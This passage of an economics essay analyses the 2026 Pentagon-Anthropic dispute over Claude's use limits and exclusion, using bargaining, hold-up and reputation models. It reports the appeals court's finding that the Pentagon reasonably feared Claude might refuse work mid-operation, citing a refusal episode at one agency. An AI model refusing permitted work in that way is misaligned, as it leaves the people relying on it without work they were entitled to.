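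Several features of the Pentagon's purchase made its price hard to adjust. Four developers received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling, although their systems and policies differed. Hegseth's January memo left officials little room to grant an exception in exchange for a discount. A military official may also see little benefit in a discount, since the savings may not go to the people who have to work with the restriction.

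Even a negotiable price may not be able to fall far enough. Suppose the threat would cost the developer 500 instead of 50. The formula then gives a price of −175, so the developer would have to pay the government to take its system. If the price cannot fall below zero, Nash's rule selects whichever of two deals at a price of zero has the larger product of gains over disagreement. Keeping the restriction gives the government a gain of 110 and the developer a gain of 460, for a product of 50,600. Dropping it gives gains of 140 and 410, for a product of 57,400. The restriction is therefore dropped, even though this lowers the combined gain by 20, because the developer has nothing else to concede.

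Anthropic was probably closer to this position than to the one with a price of 50. By its own estimate, it stood to lose far more from the government's measures than the whole agreement was worth, so even offering the service for free could not have offset the threat. The Chicago argument works best when the threat is small compared with the contract, which the designation was not.

Yet Anthropic refused, while the developer in the fixed-price example accepts. Before the deadline, Zvi (2026) reported in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that prediction markets gave only a 14% chance that the company would comply. Either Anthropic doubted the threat or it objected very strongly to dropping the limits.

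### Limits that are hard to write or not for sale

Coase himself called costless bargaining a "very unrealistic assumption". Parties have to find each other, negotiate, draft a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. In the example, keeping the restriction is worth 20 more to the parties together than removing it. If writing and policing the restriction costs more than 20, the parties won't bargain to add it to a contract that lacks it, so the government's standard clause determines whether the restriction applies.

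These limits were hard to draft. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligning Anthropic* recounts claims, which it says are unproven, that the Pentagon asked whether it could use Claude against an incoming missile and Amodei replied that they would work it out. Anthropic reportedly offered an exception for missile defence later. The essay objects that one could invent a dozen more such cases, and a buyer planning for war would want the answers beforehand. "Mass surveillance" is no easier to define. Inspection was harder still, because Anthropic had no access to the risk scores that the military's version of Claude recorded for users' prompts.

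Coase also noted that a government, unlike a firm, can "avoid the market altogether" by conscripting people or seizing property. Hegseth threatened to do something similar under the Defense Production Act. A government that can compel supply doesn't have to learn what the restriction is worth to the developer, and has less reason to negotiate a discount for leaving it in place.

The model can treat a principle as a very large cost. If dropping the restriction cost the developer 500, the restriction would survive more easily than before. But this assumes the developer would sell the principle for enough money, and a sale might destroy it. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and erode the purpose for which it was founded. Employees who joined for that purpose would probably not feel better about the change if the company were paid well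 for it.

The starting point also matters, because a company that already has its limits can refuse any sum, while one that has to buy them back can offer only what it can afford. This is why Medema's stronger claim excludes valuations that depend on wealth. The Pentagon had its own principle, that a supplier should have no veto over lawful operations. If neither side will give up its position for money, there may be no price at which they can do business, and the efficient result is then for them to part ways.

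Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer refuses terms on principle or would accept them for a high enough price. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) leaves open whether Anthropic refused out of institutional commitment, as commercial positioning, or to reach a compromise. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* takes the refusal as evidence of sincerity because it put the company's income at risk. That risk is reasonable evidence that Anthropic valued the limits highly, but weaker evidence that no payment would have been enough, since there is no sign that anyone offered one.

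### What neither side knows about the other

Even if the price is flexible, drafting is free and everything is for sale, bargaining can fail because each side knows only its own valuation. A developer that wants a large payment will overstate how much it minds dropping a limit, and a government that wants to pay little will understate how much it needs the change.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully overcome this problem. They considered one seller and one buyer, each with a private valuation of an object that the other regards as random. The valuations are independent and may fall anywhere in their ranges, which overlap, so neither player can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. Either player may decline to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure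 leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers every possible bargaining procedure by using the revelation principle. Whatever the rules of a negotiation, one can imagine a mediator who asks each side for its true valuation and then plays that side's equilibrium strategy for it. Neither side has a reason to lie, because the mediator plays the strategy that side would have chosen itself. So it is enough to study procedures in which each side does best by reporting its valuation truthfully. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that such procedures must let the players keep some of the gains as a reward for truthfulness, and that the rewards needed for perfectly efficient trade add up to more than the trade produces.

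When both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25. That misses 44% of the worthwhile trades, though these are the less valuable ones and account for about 16% of the possible gains. A simple game achieves this best result. Both players name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the average. In equilibrium, each player shades its price to get a better deal:

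$$\text{seller asks } \tfrac{2}{3}c + 25, \qquad \text{buyer offers } \tfrac{2}{3}v + 8\tfrac{1}{3}$$

Here $c$ is the seller's valuation and $v$ is the buyer's.

The same reasoning applies to the restriction, which is worth 50 to the developer and costs the government 30. If the developer's policy is the starting point, the restriction stays, which is the efficient outcome. But if the contract starts out unrestricted, the developer has to buy the restriction from the government. The developer offers 41.7 and the government asks for 45, so the restriction stays out of the contract and the two sides lose a joint gain of 20. With private information, then, the starting terms can decide the outcome even when negotiating costs nothing. This explains the fight over the wording of GSA's standard clause better than Coase's original argument does.

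The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each valuation can take only two values and a single posted price produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility depends on how the players value money, and that efficient trade becomes possible if the players are sufficiently risk-averse. Anthropic probably was not that risk-averse about the contract alone, but it may well have been about the designation.

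The posted-price exception suggests that the Pentagon could have offered any developer, say, an extra 20 to drop its restriction. Only developers with a cost below 20 would have accepted, and since removal is worth 30 to the government, every acceptance would have created value. Under the threat in the fixed-price example, every developer with a cost below 80 gives in, including many whose loss is larger than the government's gain. The government also learns less about which developers care about their restrictions.

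### The case for walking away

On the Chicago view, the buyer should leave if no price suits both sides. Several commentators with little else in common thought the Pentagon should have done that. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told Metz (2026), in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, that the correct response was "to just cancel the contract and walk away". Wildeford argues in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that when a buyer's requirements change, the normal result is termination, "not coercion". Chatham House points out that a buyer who dislikes a contract can look for another. Strange Loop Canon argues that each side could reasonably refuse the other's terms, but that it was false to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It blames a clash of personalities for ending talks that were close to success.

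Judge Lin used the same point as evidence of motive. As Fortune (2026) reported in March, she wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". She inferred that the broader measures were meant as punishment.

Astral Codex Ten gives the most detailed account of how the Pentagon could leave the contract. It says the Pentagon should cancel, pay the usual damages and connect OpenAI's or Google's models to its classified systems, or use Grok if both companies refused. The essay's description of the switch as a "minor annoyance" proved too optimistic.

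The federal appeals court in Washington accepted an argument for going further than cancellation. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) explains that the court upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law on 25 September. The court found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Claude might refuse to work during an operation, and held that this statute does not require a hostile motive. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had examined a month earlier and found unremarkable. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.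 The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

If the appeals court's reasoning holds, the Pentagon would not have removed Claude from its contractors' products by cancelling the contract. A private buyer with that worry would specify in its contracts which components its suppliers may use, and would expect them to charge more. The Pentagon could probably have done the same contract by contract.

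## The view that each side fears being trapped by the other

In the examples so far, neither side had spent money on the relationship before bargaining began. Real partners do, and what they spend it on may be useless with any other partner. Once one side has invested, the other can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. A party that expects this will invest too little or pay for protection it would not otherwise need, so hold-up can waste value even when bargaining is easy.

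### How an investment becomes a trap

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) use a printing press to explain the problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. The owner charges a publisher $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its payment to just over $3,500 without losing the press. The $2,000 difference is an "appropriable quasi-rent". The owner needed that money to justify buying the press, but will keep the press running without it.

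The owner can exploit the publisher too. A daily newspaper can't wait for another press, so the owner might invent a breakdown and ask for more money. Even an illegal threat to remove the press is credible, because the newspaper would suffer before a court could act. Competition among press owners does not prevent this, because the publisher depends on one press after it signs, even if it had many to choose from before.

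The running example, still with invented figures in millions of dollars and a one-year contract, shows how hold-up discourages investment. The restricted system is worth 100 to the government and costs the developer 40. Suppose the government must first spend 35 to build the system into its classified networks, and this work is useless with any other model. The project still creates a joint gain of 25. If the parties could agree on a binding price beforehand, Nash's rule would set it at 52.5 and each would gain 12.5. But once the government has spent the 35, a new round of bargaining gives a price of 70. The government gains 30 from that deal but loses 5 overall, so it won't integrate the system if it foresees this outcome.

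Klein and Alchian worked at UCLA, but their theory is close to the Chicago School. It builds on Coase's 1937 question of why firms make things themselves when they could buy them, and it appeared in Chicago's *Journal of Law and Economics*.

### What a contract leaves out

A contract that covered every contingency would prevent hold-up, but nobody can write one. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied the costs of making and enforcing contracts, argued in 1979 that buyers and sellers will behave opportunistically when their contract does not specify how to divide a large gain that arises later. Williamson, like Klein and colleagues, saw a merger as the likely remedy.

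Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that a merger changes who decides whatever the contract does not mention, though a supplier who becomes an employee is no less self-interested. If a publisher orders a fixed number of books and later wants a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart call such powers residual rights of control and define ownership as holding them.

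In their model, the manager of each firm first makes investments too complex to describe in a contract. Later, when everyone can see what needs doing, the firms negotiate freely and always reach the efficient decision, but an owner gets more of the gain because an owner can refuse. A manager who expects to get less will invest less at the start, so control should go to the side whose investment matters more. The owner cannot promise to interfere only when that would help, because nobody could specify the residual rights in advance.

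An "any lawful use" clause transfers residual rights, giving the government every legal use that nobody thought of when the parties signed. Someone must still decide whether a new case falls under a ban, even if there are only two narrow bans that would seem to leave the government with nearly all of these rights. The arguments about incoming missiles and drone swarms were of this kind. The two sides could agree on every case they could list and still fear each other's judgment about the next one. Sam Hammond, chief economist at the think tank FAI, similarly said that Anthropic did not trust the Pentagon always to use Claude appropriately, and the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to allow every relevant use (FAI, 2026).

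### Did the classic hold-up happen?

For decades, economists illustrated hold-up with Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors (GM). As Klein and colleagues told it, GM agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. The contract protected Fisher from a threat by GM to go elsewhere once Fisher had bought specialised machinery, but it also left GM exposed. When demand rose sharply, GM thought the price too high, and Fisher refused to build plants beside GM's. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

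Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, objected that there was no hold-up. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919. Fisher put its new plants of 1922 and 1923 near GM's, and GM paid for at least some of Fisher's plants. The Fisher brothers also held senior posts at GM, so they were unlikely to be sabotaging it. While touring American factories in 1931 and 1932, Coase had learned that customers often bought the specialised equipment themselves and left it in the supplier's plant. He thought that long-term contracts and concern for future business usually kept opportunism in check. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, likewise found trust between the firms before the merger.

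In a reply, *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, Klein (2000) accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924 but placed the hold-up in 1925, when GM's output rose by 42%. GM wanted a body plant in Flint, Michigan, but Fisher kept making Buick bodies 57 miles away in Detroit and could add its 17.6% markup to the extra labour and transport costs. With only four years left on the contract, Fisher had reason to fear that if it built in Flint, GM could force worse terms on it at renewal.

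Coase wrote a second attack, in which he criticised economists for trusting theory without checking facts, according to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007). Benjamin Klein answered with new evidence of a hold-up in 1922, according to Peter Klein's *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007). But Benjamin Klein had earlier counted 1922 among the successful years, so Fisher Body is a shaky example. The logic of hold-up is still sound, but Coase was probably right that firms often find ways to contain it.

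### Who was trapped in 2026

The Pentagon had good reason to feel trapped, because Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at FAI, said that the department "has no backups" and couldn't fix this quickly. According to FAI, Ball added that the Pentagon appeared to have fallen short of a Biden-era directive to avoid depending on a single vendor.

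The investments specific to Claude included connecting it to Maven and other classified systems, and probably also the habits of the staff who used it. Replacing it took about seven months, from March to October. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that on 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A supplier that wanted to exploit the Pentagon would have had roughly half a year to do so.

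The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would refuse some uses, alter the model or withdraw it. Michael stressed refusal in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that military suppliers make weapons and cannot depend on software whose terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. These bans are broader than the two that Anthropic had insisted on keeping, so Michael may have been describing its ordinary commercial terms. On alteration, the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Withdrawal would do harm more slowly, because Anthropic could not reach a copy that the military had already installed and could only stop supporting and updating it.

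Anthropic did not behave like a supplier exploiting a captive customer. There is no sign that it asked for more money or added new limits, and it dropped most of its existing limits and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But it kept the last two limits when the Pentagon had no substitute ready, and it may have counted on that.

Anthropic had its own reason to feel trapped. It had built Claude Gov and gone through 18 months of vetting for a facility clearance, and then the Pentagon demanded that it rewrite terms both had signed. That order of events fits the theory, but the sums probably don't, because Anthropic had invested fairly little that only the Pentagon could use. It has published no figure for the cost of Claude Gov, but much of the underlying technology presumably also serves its commercial customers, and other agencies could use the clearance.

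Most of the government's leverage came from the harm it could do to the rest of Anthropic's business. Hold-up theory barely covers this kind of leverage. The closest discussion is Klein and colleagues' footnote on private investment in politically unstable countries, where investors can't predict how the government will define and enforce property rights.

### Promises that enforce themselves

In Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), each side stays in a relationship unless its gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of the gains it expects from continuing.

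In the running example, the government gains 30 a year from the restricted system at a price of 70. Ignoring the restriction would be worth another 30. Suppose the government breaks its promise for a year, and the developer then stops supplying it for good. Let $g$ be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, $s$ the yearly surplus from continuing, $r$ the yearly value of the best alternative, and $\delta$ the discount factor, which is what a dollar next year is worth today. The government keeps its promise if:

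$$g \ \le\ \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(s-r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ \ge\ \frac{g}{g+s-r}$$

With $g = 30$, $s = 30$ and no alternative, the discount factor must be at least 0.5. If a rival developer offers the government 20 a year, the government loses only 10 a year by ending the relationship, and the discount factor must be at least 0.75.

These thresholds are harder to meet than they look, because the discount factor must also reflect the chance that the relationship will end anyway. Suppose a dollar next year is worth 95 cents now, and each year there is a 20% chance that an election, a new secretary or a better model ends the arrangement. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which is barely high enough to sustain the promise when a rival is available.

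Secrecy makes it harder still. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. If a developer takes two years instead of one to discover a breach, the threshold without a rival rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Circumstances can also change after the parties sign. Klein uses the term "self-enforcing range" for the conditions under which each side has more to lose than to gain by exploiting the other. In his account, the surge in demand for cars pushed Fisher and GM outside that range. A war could push the parties to an AI contract outside it too. If the war doubled the gain from ignoring the restriction, from 30 to 60, the threshold with a rival available would rise to 0.86.

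The same arithmetic applies to the developer's promises, which gives the government a reason not to drive the price too low. Klein and colleagues argue that a buyer can secure reliability by paying a price high enough that the supplier would not want to lose the business. At a price of 70, the developer earns 30 a year above its costs. At 50, the price under the threat in the previous section, it earns 10. If it could gain 30 by breaking a promise, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.75 to keep the promise at the lower price, compared with 0.5 at the higher one.

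A known end date causes another problem. Neither side has future business to protect in the last period, so both expect cheating then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the period before, and the same logic applies to each earlier period. A reputation with others can prevent this unravelling. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, gives the example of Project Maven, for which Google originally built software to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the work, but it declined and only later decided not to seek follow-on contracts. Trope suggests that Google may have worried about its legal duty to keep working during a dispute and about its past-performance record, which federal agencies consult when they award contracts. There is no comparable formal record of how agencies treat their suppliers, although developers can learn about it from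 the news.

Telser's condition does not explain the Pentagon's demand well. The Pentagon said it had no immediate plans for either forbidden use, so it would have gained almost nothing by breaking the limits in 2026 and had good reason to keep the terms. It may have placed much more value on control over later, unforeseen uses. It may also have cared about what other developers would learn from an exception for Anthropic.

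### Terms that one side can reopen

Writing a price or a use limit into the contract protects a developer's investment only if the other side cannot reopen the terms later. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, with AI systems playing the buyer and the seller.

In the game, the seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer. The adaptation raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, and nobody else wants it. Without a contract, the buyer can wait until the seller has spent the money and then offer $1,000. The seller accepts, because refusing would bring in nothing, and ends up $7,000 worse off than if it had done nothing.

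An option to buy at $15,000 solves the problem if it also rules out any other sale. The buyer uses the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller adapts it and makes $7,000. If the buyer can let the option lapse and name a new price, the seller loses this protection, and theory predicts that it won't invest.

People do not follow this prediction. Hoppe and Schmitz published a laboratory experiment in 2011 that used the same basic numbers, in euros. Yao and colleagues repeated the game 1,440 times with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, across 96 business scenarios, five sets of rules and three pairings of the models.

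| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None; the buyer names a price afterwards | 41.5% | 0% |
| None, but with $15,000 as a non-binding reference price | Not tested | 0% |
| Sale at a fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, renegotiation allowed | 67.2% | 0% |

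The models were told to maximise profit, but removing this instruction did not change any investment result in the three sets of rules that Yao and colleagues retested. When they changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even on an unadapted product, no seller paid to adapt it, which suggests the models were not investing just because an option existed. In a separate test, the models played buyers who could invest. They invested only when they set the price themselves, and they chose the most profitable amount in all 768 decisions.

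The results have clear limits. Each game was played once, so neither side could build a reputation or punish the other later. The rules stated every payoff and allowed few moves. The main results come from only two models, and the human figures come from a different laboratory setting.

Even so, a developer's position resembles the renegotiable option, because a government that can cancel, order changes or threaten a designation can either accept the agreed terms or try to impose new ones. Claude Gov was also the kind of investment the experiment examined, since it raised the product's value to the customer. A developer that reasoned like the AI sellers would not have built it without better protection.

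Hoppe and Schmitz think a contract leads people to invest more, even if one side can reopen it, because it shapes what each side feels entitled to. Anthropic's leaders may have felt entitled to the terms the Pentagon had signed, though neither experiment studied a refusal like theirs. If agencies and developers ever leave such negotiations to AI agents, that sense of entitlement may offer less protection.

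### What the remedies fix and what they break

The Pentagon's main remedy has been to sign up more suppliers, so that another can take over if one refuses a task or withdraws. Klein and colleagues count standby capacity as a cost of hold-up, because a buyer who trusted its supplier would not need it. In the integration example, connecting a second model for another 35 would bring the total to 70, more than the 60 that a year's contract creates, so the backup would pay off only over a longer period. A backup also makes the government's own promises less believable, because a good alternative raised the threshold in Telser's condition from 0.5 to 0.75.

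The new suppliers may also become hard to replace. According to Vincent, the Pentagon has begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. The more closely a model fits one customer's work, the more the developer and the customer both lose if they stop working together.

The government could instead hold its own copy of the model, much as Coase's manufacturers owned the equipment in their suppliers' plants. The developer could not switch off or change the copy after delivering it. But the copy would soon fall behind newer models, and the government would need rights and skills to maintain it. Trope cites a 2006 report in which Congress's audit office found that a lack of technical data rights had limited the military's plans for maintaining its C-17 and F-22 aircraft. In an August 2025 guide, the Pentagon tells its buyers to seek the rights they need to maintain and upgrade AI systems.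 The developer, meanwhile, would have only a written promise to protect its limits on how the model is used, and would have one more copy of its most valuable asset to worry about.

Notice periods are less burdensome. If Anthropic had been required to give seven months' notice before ending support, the Pentagon would have had about as long as it needed to replace Claude. But once a supplier gives notice, both sides know when the relationship will end, and the supplier has little reason to do more than the contract requires until then.

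Termination rights help the side that holds them and worry the other. The government can usually cancel for its own convenience, which puts the developer's contract-specific investments at risk. A cancellation fee that covered those investments would protect the developer, but it might keep the government with a supplier it should leave. A developer's right to quit after a breach would make its limits on use easier to enforce, but the Pentagon would fear losing the system in the middle of an operation. The parties could combine the fee with a right to quit that takes effect only after a notice period, but the forbidden use might continue during that period.

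Government ownership would settle who decides on unforeseen uses. FAI's experts saw the threat to use the Defense Production Act as a step toward it. Ball called the threat "quasi-nationalization", and Hammond called it "soft nationalization". The theory gives little support for going that far. Klein and colleagues expect a buyer to own assets that are highly specific to it, but a frontier model has many other customers. Grossman and Hart's model also suggests that the developer's managers would invest less if the government could overrule them. The government could buy only the military version and leave the underlying model with the developer, but it would have to bargain again whenever it wanted a newer one.

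## The view that exclusion is a tool of extraction and deterrence

Fear of being trapped can explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Chicago theory of politics suggests that officials can gain by threatening a firm with costly action and then accepting money or a concession not to take it. On this view, exclusion is most useful as a threat, and an official who carries it out has either miscalculated or wants other firms to notice.

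### What officials have to sell

Economists long assumed that governments regulate industries to correct market failures. Ginsburg (1999), in *A New Economic Theory of Regulation*, recounts how that belief weakened. Airlines and trucking had no plausible market failure to correct, and Stigler and Friedland doubted that regulation had much effect on the price of electricity. Stigler proposed instead that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. In Peltzman's version, the regulator also needs consumers' support, so it sets a price between the competitive and monopoly levels.

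In Becker's 1983 model of competing pressure groups, the victims of a wasteful policy lose more than its beneficiaries gain, so the victims have more reason to spend money fighting it. Becker concluded that political competition tends to favour less wasteful policies.

Exclusion ought to do badly in such a contest. In the running example, whose figures are invented, it destroys $120 million of joint value a year. Four technology trade associations, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs for Anthropic, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. One of the two designations has survived anyway, perhaps because pressure groups have less influence over a court reviewing a wartime decision than over a legislature.

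In the Chicago view of regulation, officials mostly hand out favours. Sidak, in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, describes the function of regulation in this view as creating rents, meaning income above what a firm needs to stay in business. McChesney, in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*, pointed out that officials can also threaten the rents a firm already has. According to the Independent Institute's review of his later book, *Money for Nothing*, his main complaint is that earlier models treated politicians as passive brokers. In his account, a politician can propose a costly rule, and the firm will pay up to the cost of the rule to have it withdrawn. One of his cases is a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose known defects. Dealers lobbied and contributed to members of Congress, who vetoed the rule in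 1982.

The developer in the fixed-price example was in the same position as the dealers. It believed the threat and dropped the restriction, and the government paid nothing for the change. Hegseth demanded control rather than campaign money, but his method resembles the one McChesney describes.

The theory fits the end of the dispute less well. An official collects nothing from a firm by punishing it, so both should prefer to settle, and officials should seldom carry out such threats. McChesney allowed for exceptions, because politicians may have to carry out some threats to keep others believable.

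### An empty threat in a single encounter

Suppose the price is fixed at 70 and the developer has refused to drop the restriction. The government now has three options.

| What the government does after a refusal | Government's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Buys with the restriction | 30 | 30 |
| Walks away | 0 | 0 |
| Excludes the developer | −10 | −50 |

A government that will never bargain with another developer buys with the restriction, because 30 is the best it can get. The developer can predict this, so it refuses to give in. It gave in in the earlier fixed-price example only because the example assumed that the government would carry out its threat. A better rival system would not make exclusion credible either. If walking away were worth 35, the government would walk away, which is milder for the developer than exclusion.

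A government that buys from many developers has more to consider. Excluding one of them costs it 40, the difference between 30 and −10. Each later developer that surrenders raises its payoff from 30 to 60. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today and one developer comes up for negotiation each year, one surrender is worth 27 and two are worth:

$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.9^2 \times 30 = 27 + 24.3 = 51.3$$

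The government loses 40 by excluding a developer, and it takes two later surrenders to make up for that loss. Exclusion therefore looks worthwhile if it frightens at least two later developers into surrendering.

Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that this plan has a flaw. He imagined a chain with shops in 20 towns, where a local competitor in each town decides in turn whether to open. The chain could start a price war in the first town to scare off the other 19 competitors. But in the last town nobody is left to scare, so the chain will not fight there. The same reasoning then rules out a fight in each earlier town, just as it rules out cooperation in a relationship with a known end date. By the same logic, when a government faces a known list of developers, every one of them refuses and gets the restricted deal. Selten accepted the argument but still thought a sensible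 chain would fight early, which is why he called it a paradox.

The unravelling occurs only if there is a known last developer. Without one, exclusion can be worthwhile for the government if one developer surrenders every year afterwards and the discount factor is at least 40/70, or about 0.57. However, an open-ended game also has an equilibrium in which no developer believes the government and the government never excludes anyone. Theory alone does not determine which of the two outcomes the players will settle on.

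### A reputation for toughness

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson avoided the paradox by assuming that competitors are unsure what kind of chain they face. In the example, suppose there is a small chance that the government is "tough", meaning that it excludes every developer that refuses, however much this hurts the government. Otherwise it is "ordinary" and has the payoffs in the table. An ordinary government can exclude a developer to look tough.

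A developer loses 50 by surrendering and 80 if the government excludes it, so it surrenders when the chance of exclusion is at least 50/80, or 62.5%. The last developer knows that only a tough government would exclude it, so it surrenders only if it is at least 62.5% sure that the government is tough. Earlier developers surrender at a lower level of certainty because they know that an ordinary government also has a reason to exclude them, to appear tough.

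Take the case with three developers left, and let $p$ be the chance that the government is tough. After an exclusion, the next developer raises its estimate to $p$ divided by the overall chance of exclusion. An ordinary government cannot exclude so often that this estimate falls below 62.5%, since the later developers would then refuse and the exclusion would have achieved nothing. So, as long as $p$ is below 62.5%:

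$$\Pr(\text{exclusion}) = \frac{p}{0.625}$$

This reaches 62.5% when $p$ is about 39%, at which point the first of the three developers surrenders. The same calculation for longer lists gives the following thresholds.

| Developers left, including the one now deciding | Chance of a tough government at which it surrenders |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 62.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 39.1% |
| 5 or 6 | 24.4% |
| 7 or 8 | 15.3% |
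| 9 or 10 | 9.5% |

The thresholds fall in steps of two because the government needs two later surrenders to make up for one exclusion. With ten developers on the list, a suspicion of about one in ten is enough to make the first developer give in. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts reached a similar conclusion in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982).

In this equilibrium the early developers give in without testing the government, so exclusions are rare. One can still happen if a developer thinks the government is unlikely to be tough, or if its loss from dropping the restriction is above 80, in which case it refuses even when punishment is certain. Anthropic could have refused for either reason. The government had hardly used these powers, so Anthropic had little history to judge by, and the government had more to gain from demonstrating its toughness than it would have had with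 a longer record. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found one earlier public case, a 2025 order against the Swiss cybersecurity firm Acronis that covered only intelligence contracts.

Several observers thought the government was making a demonstration to other companies. Michael Posner, in *With Us or Against Us*, wrote before the designation that Hegseth was trying to make an example of Anthropic. Jennifer Huddleston, in the Cato Institute's *Pentagon's Threat to Blacklist Anthropic Raises Constitutional, Industry Concerns*, expected a blacklisting to signal to many other firms how far the government would go. Endrias and Rozenshtein said the aim was to ensure that no future developer "dares negotiate terms the Pentagon dislikes". These are inferences about purpose from public behaviour, which might have had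 another cause.

Deterrence can also drive developers away from government work. The unrestricted deal at a price of 70 leaves the developer with −20, so one that foresees the threat would rather stay out and get 0. The government then also gets 0, instead of the 30 from a restricted deal. If two later developers surrender and a third stays away, the gain from the original exclusion falls from 51.3 to 29.4, which no longer covers the 40. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2026) that pressure of this kind could make technology companies warier of working with the government. Rivals did sign agreements with the Pentagon after February, but some may have been willing to do so even without the example of the exclusion.

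### Exclusion through contractors

Anthropic's direct sales to the Pentagon were small, so the threat depended on third parties. A contractor that wanted to keep its defence work would have to drop Anthropic, even if it had no quarrel with the company. According to the lawyers Endrias and Rozenshtein, Hegseth's announcement would have reached Amazon and Google, military contractors that also supply Anthropic's computing power. They point out that comparable restrictions on the Chinese firm Huawei had taken an act of Congress.

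The Pentagon can recruit contractors in this way without giving up much. Suppose the developer's loss of 50 is the profit of 5 it makes from each of ten contractors. Each contractor also gains 5 from using the developer's model instead of the next best one, and earns 20 from defence work. A contractor told to choose gives up the 5 to keep the 20. If all ten refused, the Pentagon could not replace them and would have to back down, and each would keep 25. But a contractor that refuses alone loses 20. It is a Nash equilibrium for all ten to comply and also for all ten to refuse, but contractors that cannot coordinate will probably comply.

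The Chicago School's well-known reply to such arguments, made by Aaron Director and Edward Levi in 1956 and later by Robert Bork and Richard Posner, is that a firm cannot make its customers shun a rival without compensating them. Customers who lose by giving up the rival will want a lower price in return, so the excluding firm pays for the exclusion. The same should hold when the excluder is a buyer. A contractor that has lost a tool worth 5 will ask for 5 more in its next bid for defence work. If all ten contractors get the increase, the government's payoff from exclusion falls from −10 to −60. Excluding the developer then costs the government 90 instead of 40, and it takes four later surrenders, instead of two, to recover the cost.

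Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley found a gap in the Chicago argument in *Naked Exclusion* (1991). They considered a new firm that needs a minimum number of customers to cover its fixed costs, and an established firm that asks buyers to sign exclusive contracts. A buyer who expects the others to sign also expects the new firm to fail, so it loses nothing by signing and asks for almost no payment. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected part of the analysis in 2000. They showed that an established firm that can make different offers to different buyers can succeed even if the buyers coordinate, because it has to win over only enough of them to keep the new firm out. Approaching buyers one after another can make exclusion even cheaper.

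A frontier developer has very large fixed costs, so a contractor might reason the same way about a model whose maker is about to lose its customers, but that did not happen to Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the appeals court noted a valuation of over $900 billion since the exclusion. Contractors that dropped Claude therefore gave up a product with a future, and the Chicago point about compensation still largely applies once their existing contracts come up for renewal.

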